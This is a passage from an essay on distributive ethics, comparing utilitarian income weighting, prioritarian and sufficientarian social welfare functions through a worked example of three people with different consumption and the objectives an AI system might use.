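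At η = 1, the welfare gain depends only on the percentage rise in consumption. Doubling P's consumption adds as much welfare as doubling R's, so R's 80% rise adds more than P's 40% rise. At η = 1.5, doubling P's consumption adds ten times as much as doubling R's, and at η = 2 a hundred times as much. Higher values of η also make the result more sensitive to errors in the data. If a survey recorded P's consumption as $100 when it was really $1,000, P's weight would be ten times too high at η = 1 and a hundred times too high at η = 2.

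### Who uses such weights

British officials have an official version of this calculation. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the government's manual for appraising public spending, gives the weight on a group's gains as

(median income of the nation ÷ median income of the group)^1.3

after adjusting incomes for the size and make-up of households. A pound to a household at half the national median counts as £2.46, and a pound to one at twice the median counts as 41p. Officials who use the weights must show the unweighted figures beside them. The manual defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom, so if P lived abroad, P's gain would not count at all.

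If M's income were the national median, the formula would value A at about $19,700, B at $10,000 and C at $9,900. C does better here than in the table because the formula applies R's starting weight to the whole $80,000, even though each of those dollars is worth less to R than the one before. This shortcut is accurate enough for small changes in income but becomes less accurate as the gains get larger.

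The Treasury had meanwhile been using a different elasticity, 1, for almost the same comparison between richer and poorer people. It discounts future benefits partly because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do less for them. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, put the plausible range for Britain at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25 for both purposes. In the worked case, C comes out best at an elasticity of 1 and A at 1.25 and 1.3, and all the reversals fall within the plausible range.

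Freeman and Groom also call the 1.3 an "inequality aversion parameter", whereas the manual describes it as an estimate of how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. A utilitarian can accept the figure only as the manual describes it.

The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and cut the headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. HM Treasury reissued the manual in October 2026, and its note on the update mentions only discounting.

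The United States adopted weights of the same form in November 2023 and dropped them within about 15 months. The revised Circular A-4, which told federal agencies how to analyse regulations, let them weight costs and benefits by income with an elasticity of 1.4. At that value, a dollar to P counts about 630 times as much as a dollar to R. Kenkel, an economist who commented on the draft, thought the draft no longer described standard benefit-cost analysis, which evaluates efficiency. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that most of the government's own peer reviewers thought the changes on distribution were ill-advised.

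*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* argues that income weights could make protection against death inequitable, a criticism that matters well beyond US regulation. Suppose that what people would pay for safety rises in proportion to income. R would then pay 100 times as much as P to avoid the same small risk of death, but each of R's dollars would count for only 1/630 as much, so protecting R would count about a sixth as much as protecting P. A utilitarian needn't accept that result, because the main benefit of staying alive is life itself, not income, and an analyst can value that directly. But anyone who converts every benefit into dollars and then applies income weights risks reaching it.

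After the return to the 2003 circular, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also restored the 1992 text of the companion guidance on federal programmes. Some economists still want a revision. Cordes (2026), one of the original peer reviewers, supports one with caveats in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donations mainly to health programmes in poor countries, used η = 1 in its models in the early 2020s. Its unit of value was a doubling of one person's consumption for one year. In those units A is worth 0.49, B 0.58 and C 0.85, so R's project would rank highest. This is consistent with GiveWell sending nearly all its money to the very poor, because a charity seldom meets a project that delivers 200 times as many dollars to a rich person as to a poor one. Under the same model,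 a $400 gift would be worth 0.49 if it went to P and 0.006 if it went to R.

### People who turn money into welfare unusually well or badly

All these weights assume that the same curve relates money to welfare for everyone. Without that assumption, utilitarians have to favour whoever gains the most welfare from an extra dollar. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Maximising total utility would seem to require sacrificing everybody to it.

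Diminishing marginal utility reduces the share of resources that a utility monster should get, but doesn't remove the problem. If one person gets *k* times as much welfare as others from an extra dollar at any given level of consumption, total welfare is highest when that person consumes k^(1/η) times as much as anyone else, where η measures how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises. With *k* = 1,000, the monster should consume 1,000 times as much at η = 1 and about 32 times as much at η = 2. In a society of 1,000 ordinary people and one such monster, maximizing total welfare at η = 1 would give the monster half of all consumption.

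Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we cannot really imagine a life that goes so much better than ours, which is a reason to distrust our reaction to the example. That is a fair reply about the monster, but milder cases are easy to imagine. At η = 1.5, A beats C by a factor of only six, so C would win if R belonged to the caste in Robbins's story and really did get ten times as much satisfaction from money.

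In Sen's example from *On Economic Inequality* (1973), one person has a disability and gets half as much utility from any given income as another person, who is very good at enjoying life. Suppose they have $60,000 to divide and η = 1. The utilitarian division gives $20,000 to the disabled person and $40,000 to the other. The disabled person then has less income, in addition to getting less utility from any given income. Sen thought that a fair division should give more income to someone who would be worse off at every level of income.

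A utilitarian can point out that disability often makes money more useful. A person who needs a $5,000 wheelchair and can't afford one may gain more from an extra $5,000 than almost anybody else. This reply covers many actual cases, but not those in which money helps less, such as chronic pain that no treatment relieves.

The economist Abba Lerner offered a more general defence in 1944. If we can't tell who gets more out of money, and everyone's marginal utility falls, an equal division gives the highest expected total. Mistakes in either direction are equally likely, and the harm from giving someone too little exceeds the benefit from giving someone else too much. This is probably the best utilitarian reason for using a single curve, but it depends on not knowing how people differ, and an AI system with detailed records on individuals may have that information. If it learned a separate curve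 for each person, a utilitarian objective would lead it to move money away from those who benefit least and to reward anyone who could convince it that they enjoy money enormously. A designer who keeps one curve for everybody avoids both results, but may knowingly give up some total welfare for the sake of fairness.

### Who gets the gain

The remaining objection applies even if everyone has the same curve and we know what it is. Suppose η is 1 and a fourth option raises P's consumption from $1,000 to $1,800. That is an 80% rise, so it adds 0.588 units of welfare, as much as raising R's consumption from $100,000 to $180,000. A utilitarian has to be indifferent between the two, but most people would surely help P.

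Some of that reaction may come from discounting the rich person's gain a second time, as Greene and Baron's subjects seemed to do, or from doubting that η is 1. But the reaction doesn't go away when we spell out that R's life would improve by as much as P's, and many philosophers think it reflects a real moral difference.

Rawls objected that utilitarians do not take the distinction between persons seriously. A person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because the same person gets both. When P loses and R gains, R's gain does not compensate P. If option C also required cutting P's consumption from $1,000 to $700, then at η = 1 P would lose 0.357 units and R would gain 0.588. The total would rise, so a utilitarian would approve. Utilitarians usually reply that adding up gains does take each person seriously, because refusing to let R's larger gain outweigh P's smaller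 loss treats R's welfare as if it mattered less. This reply has some force when the two people are equally well off, but much less when one of them lives on $2.70 a day.

At η = 1.5 the conflict disappears from this example, because P's loss would be nearly eight times as large as R's gain. But η is supposed to describe how much money adds to people's lives. If the evidence supports 1 and a designer enters 1.5 to protect the poor, the objective gives the right answer here only because it overstates how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. The higher η also doesn't help P when the benefit is not money. A treatment that relieves the same pain for P and R adds the same welfare to each life, whatever the value of η, so a utilitarian system would still have no reason to treat P first. Anyone who thinks it should treat P first needs a priority weight on welfare itself.

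## The prioritarian view that gains to the worse off matter more

A prioritarian would rather help P, who is worse off, than R, even when both would gain the same amount of welfare. Parfit called this the Priority View, on which "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". A large enough gain to R can still outweigh a small gain to P. Parfit gave no rule for how large it must be, and thought we could only use our judgement.

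### Priority without equality

Egalitarians would also help P first, but because of the gap between P and the others. Prioritarians consider only how well P's own life is going. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitudes, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, P's $400 would matter just as much if M and R did not exist. A prioritarian system could therefore compare projects using only data on the people they affect, whereas an egalitarian system might also need to know how everyone else was doing.

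Parfit separates the two ideas with a divided world, in which two populations live on opposite sides of an ocean that nobody has crossed. Either half the people have 100 units of welfare and half have 200, or everybody has 140. Someone who prefers the second world, despite its lower average, can say that inequality is bad in itself, wherever it occurs, or give the prioritarian explanation that the 40 units gained by people at 100 matter more than the 60 lost by people at 200. They can't appeal to envy or domination, because neither population knows the other exists, and they can't call the inequality an injustice if injustice requires wrongdoing.

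Egalitarians and prioritarians also disagree about levelling down. If some people see well and others are partly blind, someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that it would be better in one way if everyone became completely blind. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, says this objection to egalitarianism has considerable force but isn't decisive. Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, accept the implication because they think an unfairness would disappear. Most egalitarians add that the loss of sight would make the outcome worse overall. Prioritarians see nothing good in it, which is reassuring if a powerful AI system is going to act on their view.

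The Priority View also requires deciding when to measure how badly off people are. A medical student and a retired labourer may both live on $10,000 this year, although the student will have a much more comfortable life. Parfit compares a treatment that would slightly relieve a painful illness that occasionally afflicts the rich with seaside holidays that would benefit the poor more. Someone who thinks the treatment should come first is giving priority to urgent needs rather than to people whose lives go worse as a whole. The worked case avoids this problem because P, M and R differ only in consumption, but the problem would arise for a real system with one year's income data.

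### The formula

In the notation of the earlier sections, a prioritarian ranks outcomes by

W = Σ g(uᵢ)

where *g* is increasing and strictly concave, which means that it always rises with welfare, but more and more slowly.

Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, sets out the case that Adler makes for this form. It must be an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses, and it must make no difference which person has which life. Three further conditions exclude the main rivals:

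- Moving a unit of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, so that the gap between them narrows, is an improvement. Utilitarians deny this, because the total stays the same.
- The ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on how well off the unaffected people are. Egalitarian rules that weight people by their rank break this condition.
- If one outcome is better than another, it is still better after a sufficiently small change. Leximin breaks this condition, because a tiny loss to the worst-off person can reverse its ranking.

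Many functions satisfy all of these conditions. The best known are the Atkinson family:

g(u) = u^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or g(u) = ln u when γ = 1

This is the same curve as in the previous section, with welfare in place of consumption and γ (gamma) in place of η. Otsuka and Voorhoeve trace it to the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson, who applied it to incomes around 1970. Sen later argued that it should apply to people's utility instead. If one person has twice as much welfare as another, an extra unit for the better-off person counts half as much at γ = 1 and a quarter as much at γ = 2. In Parfit's divided world, the unequal outcome ranks slightly higher at γ = 1, while the equal one ranks higher at γ = 2.

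At γ = 0 the formula is utilitarian. As γ rises, the worst-off person counts for more, and the ranking approaches leximin. Maximin, the rule associated with Rawls, is leximin without the tie-breaks. Under both rules, we would still fund A if it gave P only one extra cent a year. Nebel and Stefánsson (2022), in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, regard this as clearly too extreme. Leximin favors a trivial benefit to one person over enormous benefits to any number of people who are slightly better off but still poor.

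To apply the formula to the three projects, we need levels of welfare as well as gains. Let *u* = ln(*c*/*z*), where *z* is the consumption at which welfare is zero. This keeps η at 1, the value at which a utilitarian funds C. Let *g* also be the natural logarithm, so γ is 1.

| z | P's welfare now | R's welfare now | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
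| $500 | 0.69 | 5.30 | 0.396 | 0.104 | 0.105 | A, C, B |
| $1 | 6.91 | 11.51 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.050 | C, A, B |

When *g* is the logarithm, the value of a gain depends on its size as a proportion of the welfare the person already has. C adds 1.75 times as much welfare as A, so A wins only if R has more than 1.75 times as much welfare as P. R has 7.6 times as much when *z* is $500, so A wins, but only 1.67 times as much when *z* is $1, so C wins narrowly. The two projects tie when *z* is about $2.10 a year.

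*z* needn't be an income that anyone could live on, so it could be below $2.10 a year, and then the prioritarian might not fund A. Suppose we start with *z* at $500 and then decide that family, friendship and other things money doesn't buy add 6 units to each person's welfare. This has the same effect as lowering *z* to $1.24, and the prioritarian now funds C. Nobody's gain from any project has changed, but P's life is further above zero than we thought, which makes P's need look less urgent relative to R's.

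### Where welfare is zero

A utilitarian could ignore those 6 units because they don't change anyone's gain, but an Atkinson prioritarian has to say where zero is. A common proposal is to set zero at a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living, though it is unclear which answer on a life satisfaction scale, if any, corresponds to such a life.

The formula has worse problems when welfare is negative. If *z* is $500, someone who lives on $450 a year has negative welfare, which has no logarithm. W is then undefined for every option, including projects that don't affect this person. The square root (γ = 0.5) fails in the same way. With some other values of γ, W is defined but gives perverse results. Nebel points out that at γ = 3, making a miserable life even more miserable counts as an improvement. Restricting the formula to populations in which every life is worth living wouldn't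 help much, because nobody can be certain that a real population meets this condition.

Nebel shows that if a programmer sets zero at the worst level anyone reaches under any available option, adding an option nobody would choose can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose two people have equally miserable lives, and we can raise both by 1 unit or raise only the second by 3. If we set zero at their present level and add up the square roots of their welfare levels, helping both scores 2 and helping one scores 1.73. A third option that would make both people worse off by 100 units lowers the zero by 100. Helping both then scores 20.10 and helping one scores 20.15, so the ranking reverses, and anyone able to add such an option could change the system's decision.

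Adler's reason for using the Atkinson family is that no unit of welfare is special. If we multiply everyone's welfare by ten, the ranking of outcomes should presumably stay the same, just as a comparison of weights doesn't depend on whether we use grams or kilograms. Among prioritarian functions, only the Atkinson family meets this condition, and no prioritarian function meets it when welfare can be either positive or negative.

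Nebel's proof of the second claim starts with four people at zero. Some loss to one person, call it *w*, must exactly offset a gain of 1 to another. If scale makes no difference, a loss of 2*w* must exactly offset a gain of 2. A prioritarian must think it better to spread these changes out, so that two people gain 1 each and two people lose *w* each. But this repeats the first exchange, which was neutral, so spreading the changes out can't be better.

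Nebel rejects the test. Multiplying every welfare number by ten can mean that we have switched to a smaller unit, which should change nothing, or that everybody has really become ten times better off, which may well affect which outcome is better. The two look the same only if we treat welfare as a number without a unit. A tree that doubles in height every year grows by a factor of 2^(t/1 year) in time *t*. This formula gives the right answer whether we measure *t* in years or months, because it contains a length of time as a constant. Prioritarians can likewise include a constant amount of welfare in their formula.

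The Kolm-Pollak form, g(u) = −e^(−λu), then becomes available, where λ (lambda) is a rate per unit of welfare. It gives priority to the worse off at every level, positive or negative, and doesn't need a zero. In the worked case *z* drops out, and the ranking is the same as a utilitarian's with η = 1 + λ. For example, λ = 0.5 gives the ranking A, B, C, as in the previous section's table for η = 1.5. If we measured welfare in doublings of consumption instead, λ would be about 0.35 per doubling and nothing else would change.

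A designer who believes that η is 1 could therefore protect P without pretending that η is 1.5. The two objectives would weigh money the same way but pain differently, because at λ = 0.5 the prioritarian objective gives relief for P ten times the value of equal relief for R. The drawback is that someone has to choose λ. Nebel admits that an extra constant counts against a theory if we have no independent reason to believe in the constant, but thinks it would be unreasonable to reject an otherwise attractive view for that reason alone.

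### One person facing a risk

Otsuka and Voorhoeve return to Nagel's parent with two children. They give the healthy child 60 units of welfare in the city and 70 in the suburb, and the disabled child 39 in the city and 30 in the suburb. Many people would choose the city, although total welfare is 99 there and 100 in the suburb. In a second case, there is only one child, Cathy, who has an even chance of becoming disabled. Her parent must choose a home before anyone knows whether she will. Her welfare would match the disabled child's if she becomes disabled and the healthy child's if she doesn't, so her expected welfare is 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb.

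A prioritarian who chooses the city for the two children must also choose it for Cathy. If *g* is the square root, the city scores 7.00 on average and the suburb 6.92. But the suburb is the better prospect for Cathy, and the choice affects nobody else's welfare. The parent can't justify the city as the cautious choice either, because Otsuka and Voorhoeve use a scale on which expected welfare already reflects how much risk it would be sensible for Cathy to take.

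In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) conclude that prioritarians overlook the unity of a single life. If Cathy becomes disabled after her parent moves the family to the suburb, the parent can tell her that the move gave her the better prospects. In the two-child case, the parent could only tell the disabled child that the move helped a sibling who was already better off.

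Parfit replies with a case between these two. Tom and Ted are strangers. One is at 10 and the other at 80, but we don't know which. We can raise the worse-off man to 20 or the better-off man to 91. Each man's expected welfare is 50 if we help the worse-off man and 50.5 if we help the better-off one. By Parfit's account, Otsuka agrees that we should help the worse-off man, even though helping the better-off one would give both men better prospects. But Tom's position is just like Cathy's. Parfit asks why, if Tom turns out to be badly off and we didn't help him, his complaint would be justified only when Ted is also involved.

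This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts the verdict about Tom and Ted, though it doesn't make the verdict about Cathy any more attractive. Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, offer a way to soften that verdict, suggesting that a prioritarian can also value autonomy, which means choosing what the person would choose when only one person is affected. Otsuka and Voorhoeve try to block this by making the child too young to have settled preferences. Agmon and Hitchens respond that we could then assess the child's prospects only by relying on an objective list of goods, so the argument would trouble only prioritarians who accept such a list. Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, also defends the view against the objection. McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, defines the view in terms of risk from the start and concludes that it fails.

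A prioritarian could avoid the conflict with Cathy's interests by applying *g* to each person's expected welfare. This favours the suburb, because 50 is more than 49.5. But the same method also favours helping the better-off of Tom and Ted, since that gives each of them an expected 50.5. If we then learned which man is at 10, the square-root rule would favour helping him, by 13.42 to 12.70, whether he is Tom or Ted. We would therefore be choosing to help the better-off man while knowing that finding out which man is worse off would change our minds.

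So a prioritarian must sometimes either choose a prospect that is worse for everyone or make a choice that any further information would reverse. Harsanyi's theorem explains why this is unavoidable, because its premises rule out *g*. For an AI system, the choice is whether to average over chances before or after applying *g*. Suppose the system picks seed for a thousand farmers like P. If it applies *g* first, it may pick a safer variety than any of the farmers would want, even after they have allowed for the risk. If it averages first, it may pick a variety that it expects to ruin a hundred of them, then reverse its choice on learning which hundred.

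### Small stakes and large ones

Parfit advises us to use our judgement to decide how strong the priority should be. This assumes that our judgements about different cases fit together, and Nebel and Stefánsson argue that they don't. They borrow a method from the economist Matthew Rabin, who used it to show that an expected utility maximiser who refuses small gambles must also refuse absurdly good large ones.

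The argument has two premises. The first is that the value of an outcome is the sum of *g*(*u*) across people, where *u* is a person's welfare and *g* rises with *u* but never gets steeper. The second is a preference about small stakes. For example, whatever welfare level two people share, we would rather leave them both there than lower one by half a unit and raise the other by one.

Both people start at 100, and *D* is the value lost when one of them falls to 99.5. By the second premise, the step from 100 to 101 is worth less than *D*. Likewise, the step from 101 to 102 is worth less than the half-unit from 100.5 to 101, which is worth at most half of the step from 100 to 101 because *g* never gets steeper. Each step is therefore worth less than half of the one before, and all the steps above 100 are together worth less than 2*D*. But a fall from 100 to 99 loses at least 2*D*, so no gain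 to one person, however large, could justify a loss of one unit to the other.

A prioritarian may reply that people at very high levels need no priority, so the second premise should stop applying above some level. Nebel and Stefánsson therefore apply it only up to 100 and weaken it, so that we refuse to lower one person by 0.75 to raise the other by one. We must then prefer a world where everyone is at 75 to one where half the people are at 55 and half are at 1.67 million. If a unit is a year of very happy life, we would be turning down more than a million happy years for each person in one half of the population to avoid a loss of 20 years for each person in the other.

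The problem is sharper for the Atkinson family, because a single small preference fixes γ for every level of welfare. Suppose one person is at 49.1 and another at 50, and we can raise the first by 0.9 or the second by 1. Nebel and Stefánsson think it reasonable to help the first, since the total gain is only a tenth of a unit smaller. The logarithmic rule from the worked case favors helping the second, because 49.1 × 51 is greater than 50 × 50. Favoring the first would require a γ of about 5.6. But at that value we would also have to prefer everyone at 50 to half the people at 43 and the other half at any level, however high.

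Nebel and Stefánsson say we can look for a different theory, accept the extreme results, or give up the small preference. Their argument doesn't apply to rank-weighted egalitarian rules, but others do. Suppose such a rule forbids lowering one person by 0.9 to raise the next person in the ranking by 1, for some level of welfare at every rank in a population of 10,000. The rule must then forbid taking 2 units from half the people even if the other half would gain about 10²²⁹ units each. If we accept results like these, we have little reason to reject leximin for being extreme. If we give up the small preference instead, Nebel and Stefánsson would be inclined to bet on utilitarianism.

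Giving up the small preference seems easier to accept when people are very unequal. At γ = 1, a prioritarian weights gains to two people at 49.1 and 50 almost equally, much as a utilitarian would. The same prioritarian, with *z* at $500, gives a unit of welfare for P 7.6 times the weight of a unit for R. A designer who cares mainly about people like P and R can adopt that weighting without a firm view about tenths of a unit. One could also object that nobody has reliable intuitions about such small quantities. Nebel and Stefánsson answer that someone who distrusts these intuitions has little basis for choosing any value of γ, which is a fair warning to any designer who must set one.

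The argument also applies to utilitarians, because it works for any concave function and the numbers can be dollars. Some utilitarians explain our dislike of unequal wealth entirely by the diminishing marginal utility of money. Suppose that, for this reason, we prefer two people having equal wealth, at any level up to $100,000, to one having $1,000 more and the other $500 less. We must then prefer both having $75,000 to one having $67,000 and the other $17 trillion. It is hard to believe that losing $8,000 could by itself lower one person's welfare more than gaining $17 trillion would raise another's. Large fortunes may well harm other people, but that is a different explanation from diminishing marginal utility.

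Utilitarians who use the curve from the previous section avoid this result by accepting the small trade. They would reject it at $75,000 only if η were above 70, which is far outside the plausible range. Within that range, diminishing marginal utility still makes a dollar worth much more to P than to R, but it gives almost no reason to object to a small gap between two people who both have about $75,000.

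## The sufficientarian view that people should have enough

Prioritarians give extra weight to the worse off of any two people, even when both live comfortably. Sufficientarians think this extra concern should end once people have enough, because having enough is what matters. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the view its modern form in a 1987 essay, *Equality as a Moral Ideal*. He imagined ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, when only 40 units are available. If they shared the medicine equally, all ten would die, but unequal shares could save eight. Frankfurt thought that people who object to inequality are often troubled that some have too little, rather than that some have less than others.

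By his definition, people have enough money if they are content, or could reasonably be content, with no more than they have. They may still be unhappy, so long as a shortage of money isn't the cause.

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, reaches a similar view by criticizing prioritarianism. Suppose ten people are at 1 on a welfare scale and 15,000 are at 98. We can relieve the pain of the ten, which raises them to 51, or give each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate, which raises them to 99. If the value of a one-unit gain falls steadily from 100 at the bottom of the scale to 1 at the top, the pain relief is worth 37,750 and the chocolates 45,000. Steeper weights would favor the pain relief, but as long as each chocolate has some fixed value, giving chocolates to enough people would still outweigh it.

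Crisp then imagines a choice in Beverly Hills between giving fine wine to some rich people at 80 and giving it to some super-rich people at 90. He sees no reason to favour the merely rich, even if the groups are the same size and would benefit equally. He argues that an impartial spectator would feel compassion for the badly off, but only until they have enough. A prioritarian could reply that the extra weight is very small at such high levels, and hard to tell from none. That seems a fair answer to the wine case, but it doesn't help with the chocolates.

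### What happens above the line

In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), the philosopher Paula Casal separated two claims that sufficientarians usually make together. The positive thesis is that it is important for people to live above some threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis denies that certain further principles, such as equality and priority, are relevant. Frankfurt accepted both. In 1987 he wrote that once nobody has too little, it is "of no moral consequence" that some people have more. In his 2015 book, *On Inequality*, he put this a little more softly, calling it a matter of "no special or deliberate concern".

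Casal observes in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future* (2024) that few authors entirely reject the positive thesis, that it is important for people to have enough. The dispute is mostly about the negative thesis. If $1,095 a year is enough and P has $1,100, the negative thesis implies that P's poverty gives us no reason to help P before R, who is richer. Casal concluded in 2007 that principles of sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but cannot replace them, as Farrelly reports in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007).

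*Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* criticises the negative thesis in light of research on inequality by economists and epidemiologists. Frankfurt can reply that he denied only that inequality is bad in itself. If inequality damages people's health, it may push some of them below the line, and a sufficientarian can oppose it for that reason.

### The main rules

Let θ (theta) be the sufficiency threshold. The simplest rule, which Frankfurt's medicine example suggests, counts the people below it:

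H = the number of people with uᵢ < θ

The best outcome has the lowest H. Another rule adds up how far people fall short:

S = Σ (θ − uᵢ), taken over everyone below θ

Neither rule gives any value to gains above the line, so neither can choose between B and C when both M and R already have enough. Crisp's compassion principle avoids this by ranking benefits. Any non-trivial benefit to people below the line comes before any benefit to people above it, an absolute priority that Cato calls the very heart of sufficientarianism. Below the line, a benefit matters more the larger it is, the more people receive it and the worse off they are. Above the line, nobody has priority, and Crisp suggests that total welfare could decide.

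Kamaga, Cato and Bossert (2021), in *Critical‐level Sufficientarianism*, turned the idea into a formula:

V_below = Σ [g(uᵢ) − g(θ)], taken over everyone below θ

V_above = Σ [g(uᵢ) − g(θ)], taken over everyone at or above θ

The outcome with the higher V_below is better, and V_above only breaks ties. As in the prioritarian formula, *g* rises ever more slowly below the line, so the worst off count most there. The "critical level", the welfare at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse, equals θ in this version. The worked case has the same three people throughout, so it doesn't depend on the value of adding a fourth.

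These rules give very different results for someone far below the line. Suppose the threshold is $25,000, so that no available project can get P over it. Under a headcount, the $400 for P is worth nothing, even if nobody else loses by it, and taking $200 from P to lift someone from $24,800 to $25,000 would count as progress. If we add up shortfalls in dollars, that transfer makes no difference, because P's loss equals the other person's gain. If we measure shortfalls in the logarithm of consumption, P loses 0.223 and the other person gains 0.008, so the transfer makes things worse. Under the critical-level formula, the transfer counts as even worse, because *g* adds priority to P's loss.

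*Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021) also describes rules between a headcount and a sum of shortfalls. These rules add a fixed penalty to the shortfall of each person below the line. The larger the penalty, the closer the ranking comes to a headcount. With a threshold of $25,000, logarithmic welfare and a nearly straight *g*, option A removes 0.336 units of shortfall, while B removes 0.223 units and one penalty, so B ranks higher if the penalty is above 0.113. But with a penalty that size, taking one dollar from someone exactly at the threshold to help P would make things worse. The paper also defines a narrower class of rules that favours transfers across the line, but the headcount is not a limiting case of this class.

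### The three projects

A threshold of $1,095 a year equals $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, which it bases on the national poverty lines of poor countries. Only P is below it, and option A lifts P over it, so A is the best choice under every rule. The table adds four higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Fewest people below | Smallest shortfall in dollars | Smallest shortfall in log consumption |
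|---|---|---|---|
| $1,095 | A | A | A |
| $10,000 | Tie | A | A |
| $25,000 | B | B | A |
| $40,000 | Tie | B | B |
| $200,000 | Tie | C | C |

Counting the people below the threshold produces a tie at $10,000 and $40,000, because no project moves anyone across. At $25,000 this count favours B, because M crosses. B also removes more of the shortfall in dollars, $5,000 against $400 for A. In logs, A removes more, 0.336 against 0.223, because M's gain counts only up to the threshold. More of that gain counts as the threshold rises, and B overtakes A at $28,000. At $200,000, everyone is below the threshold before and after every project, so adding up shortfalls in logs gives the same ranking as adding up welfare at η = 1, with R's project first.

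Measuring the shortfall in dollars gives each dollar below the line the same value, whether it goes to P or to M. The choice between dollars and logs is therefore a choice about η, even though the rule is phrased as a concern for the poor.

*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, 2026) studies a rule that first reduces the largest shortfall in the population, then the next largest. The rule selects A at every threshold in the table because P always falls furthest short. But like leximin, it would select A even if the project gave P only a few cents.

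### An arbitrary line with large effects

Any exact threshold is hard to justify, and under absolute priority a lot depends on where it is set. With the threshold at $1,095 and total welfare deciding above it, the system chooses A because P, with $1,000, is below the threshold. If P had started with $1,095, just 26 cents a day more, everyone would already have had enough, and at η = 1 the system would fund R's project. Cato and Chung, in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, connect the requirement that rankings not jump like this with Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike.

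One reply is that some thresholds aren't arbitrary. Casal points out that once someone's need for food is fully met, more food brings no further nutritional benefit, whereas welfare and resources have no built-in stopping point. This suggests basing the threshold on needs. Crisp rejects the proposal because he thinks compassion would lead us to favour some transfers from the very rich to poor people whose needs are all met. Needs also vary with climate, health and what other people own, so the income that counts as enough differs from person to person.

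*The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields 2012) collects replies from other sufficientarians, who deny that a vague threshold is a problem or say that prioritarians have the same difficulty. Prioritarians do have to choose γ without much guidance, but a slightly different γ changes the value of P's gain only slightly, while a slightly different threshold can move that gain from first to last in the ranking. The comparison with prioritarianism helps sufficientarians only if they give up absolute priority.

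Basili and colleagues find the literature "remarkably elusive" about how to select a threshold, and they propose putting it to a vote. If each voter has a favourite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it, simple majority voting among an odd number of voters gives nobody a reason to misstate their preference. With a single scale, such as income, the middle proposal wins. A vote would make the choice legitimate but no less sensitive, and P would need to have a vote.

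Absolute priority also means that small gains below the threshold outrank enormous ones above it. In Crisp's example, the threshold is 25, one person is at 22 and any number of others are at 26. On this view, raising the one person to 24 is better than raising all the others to 100. Crisp thinks this is less implausible than it looks once we accept that compassion doesn't extend to the others. He also excludes trivial benefits, so a biscuit for P would not outrank a cure for M.

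Excluding trivial benefits requires another line, between trivial and non-trivial, which creates the same problem. If $20 a year is trivial to P and $21 isn't, the extra dollar makes the gain outrank any benefit to any number of people above the threshold. In *Sufficiency or Priority?* the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji describes a weaker view that has no such jump. Priority below the threshold shrinks continuously to zero as people approach it, and large gains above it can outweigh small ones below. But someone just short of enough then gets very little protection. With a threshold of $1,095, P is only $95 short, so at η = 1 R's project would probably win.

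### Risk near the threshold

Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that rare diseases and accidents will always push some people below the threshold of having enough. If small benefits above the threshold have no weight against relieving suffering below it, society must spend whatever it can on harder and harder cases. Nothing is then left for anyone to consume above the threshold, so the minimum also becomes a maximum.

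The same argument applies to a single decision. Suppose a system gives absolute priority to reducing the expected shortfall, meaning the average over a project's possible outcomes. It must then refuse any project with a one-in-a-million chance of pushing a comfortable person below the line, however much everyone would gain, unless some other change reduces the expected shortfall by as much.

Casal's version of the positive thesis requires "adequate protection" against deprivation, because bringing every patient up to sufficiency is impossible. This is sensible, but people have to decide how much protection is adequate. They will presumably consider how much those above the line would lose, and once they do, those below it no longer have absolute priority.

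A headcount makes the opposite mistake by encouraging gambles. Suppose the threshold is $1,095, and P could have either a certain gain of $90 or a coin toss between gaining $95 and losing $500. The certain gain leaves P just short of the threshold, while the toss has an even chance of getting P there. A system that minimised the expected number of people below the threshold would choose the toss, and half the time P would end up on $500 a year. Adding up shortfalls avoids this mistake, since the expected shortfall is $5 with the certain gain and $297.50 with the toss.

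### A change of weight instead of a cut-off

Shields keeps the positive thesis that we have weighty reasons to secure enough for people. He replaces the negative thesis with the claim that once people have enough, our reasons to benefit them further change in nature. Timmer (2021) calls this claim the shift thesis and notes that both defenders and critics define sufficientarianism as the positive thesis combined with either the negative thesis or the shift thesis. *Why not More Equality?* describes Shields as agnostic rather than indifferent about inequality among people who have enough.

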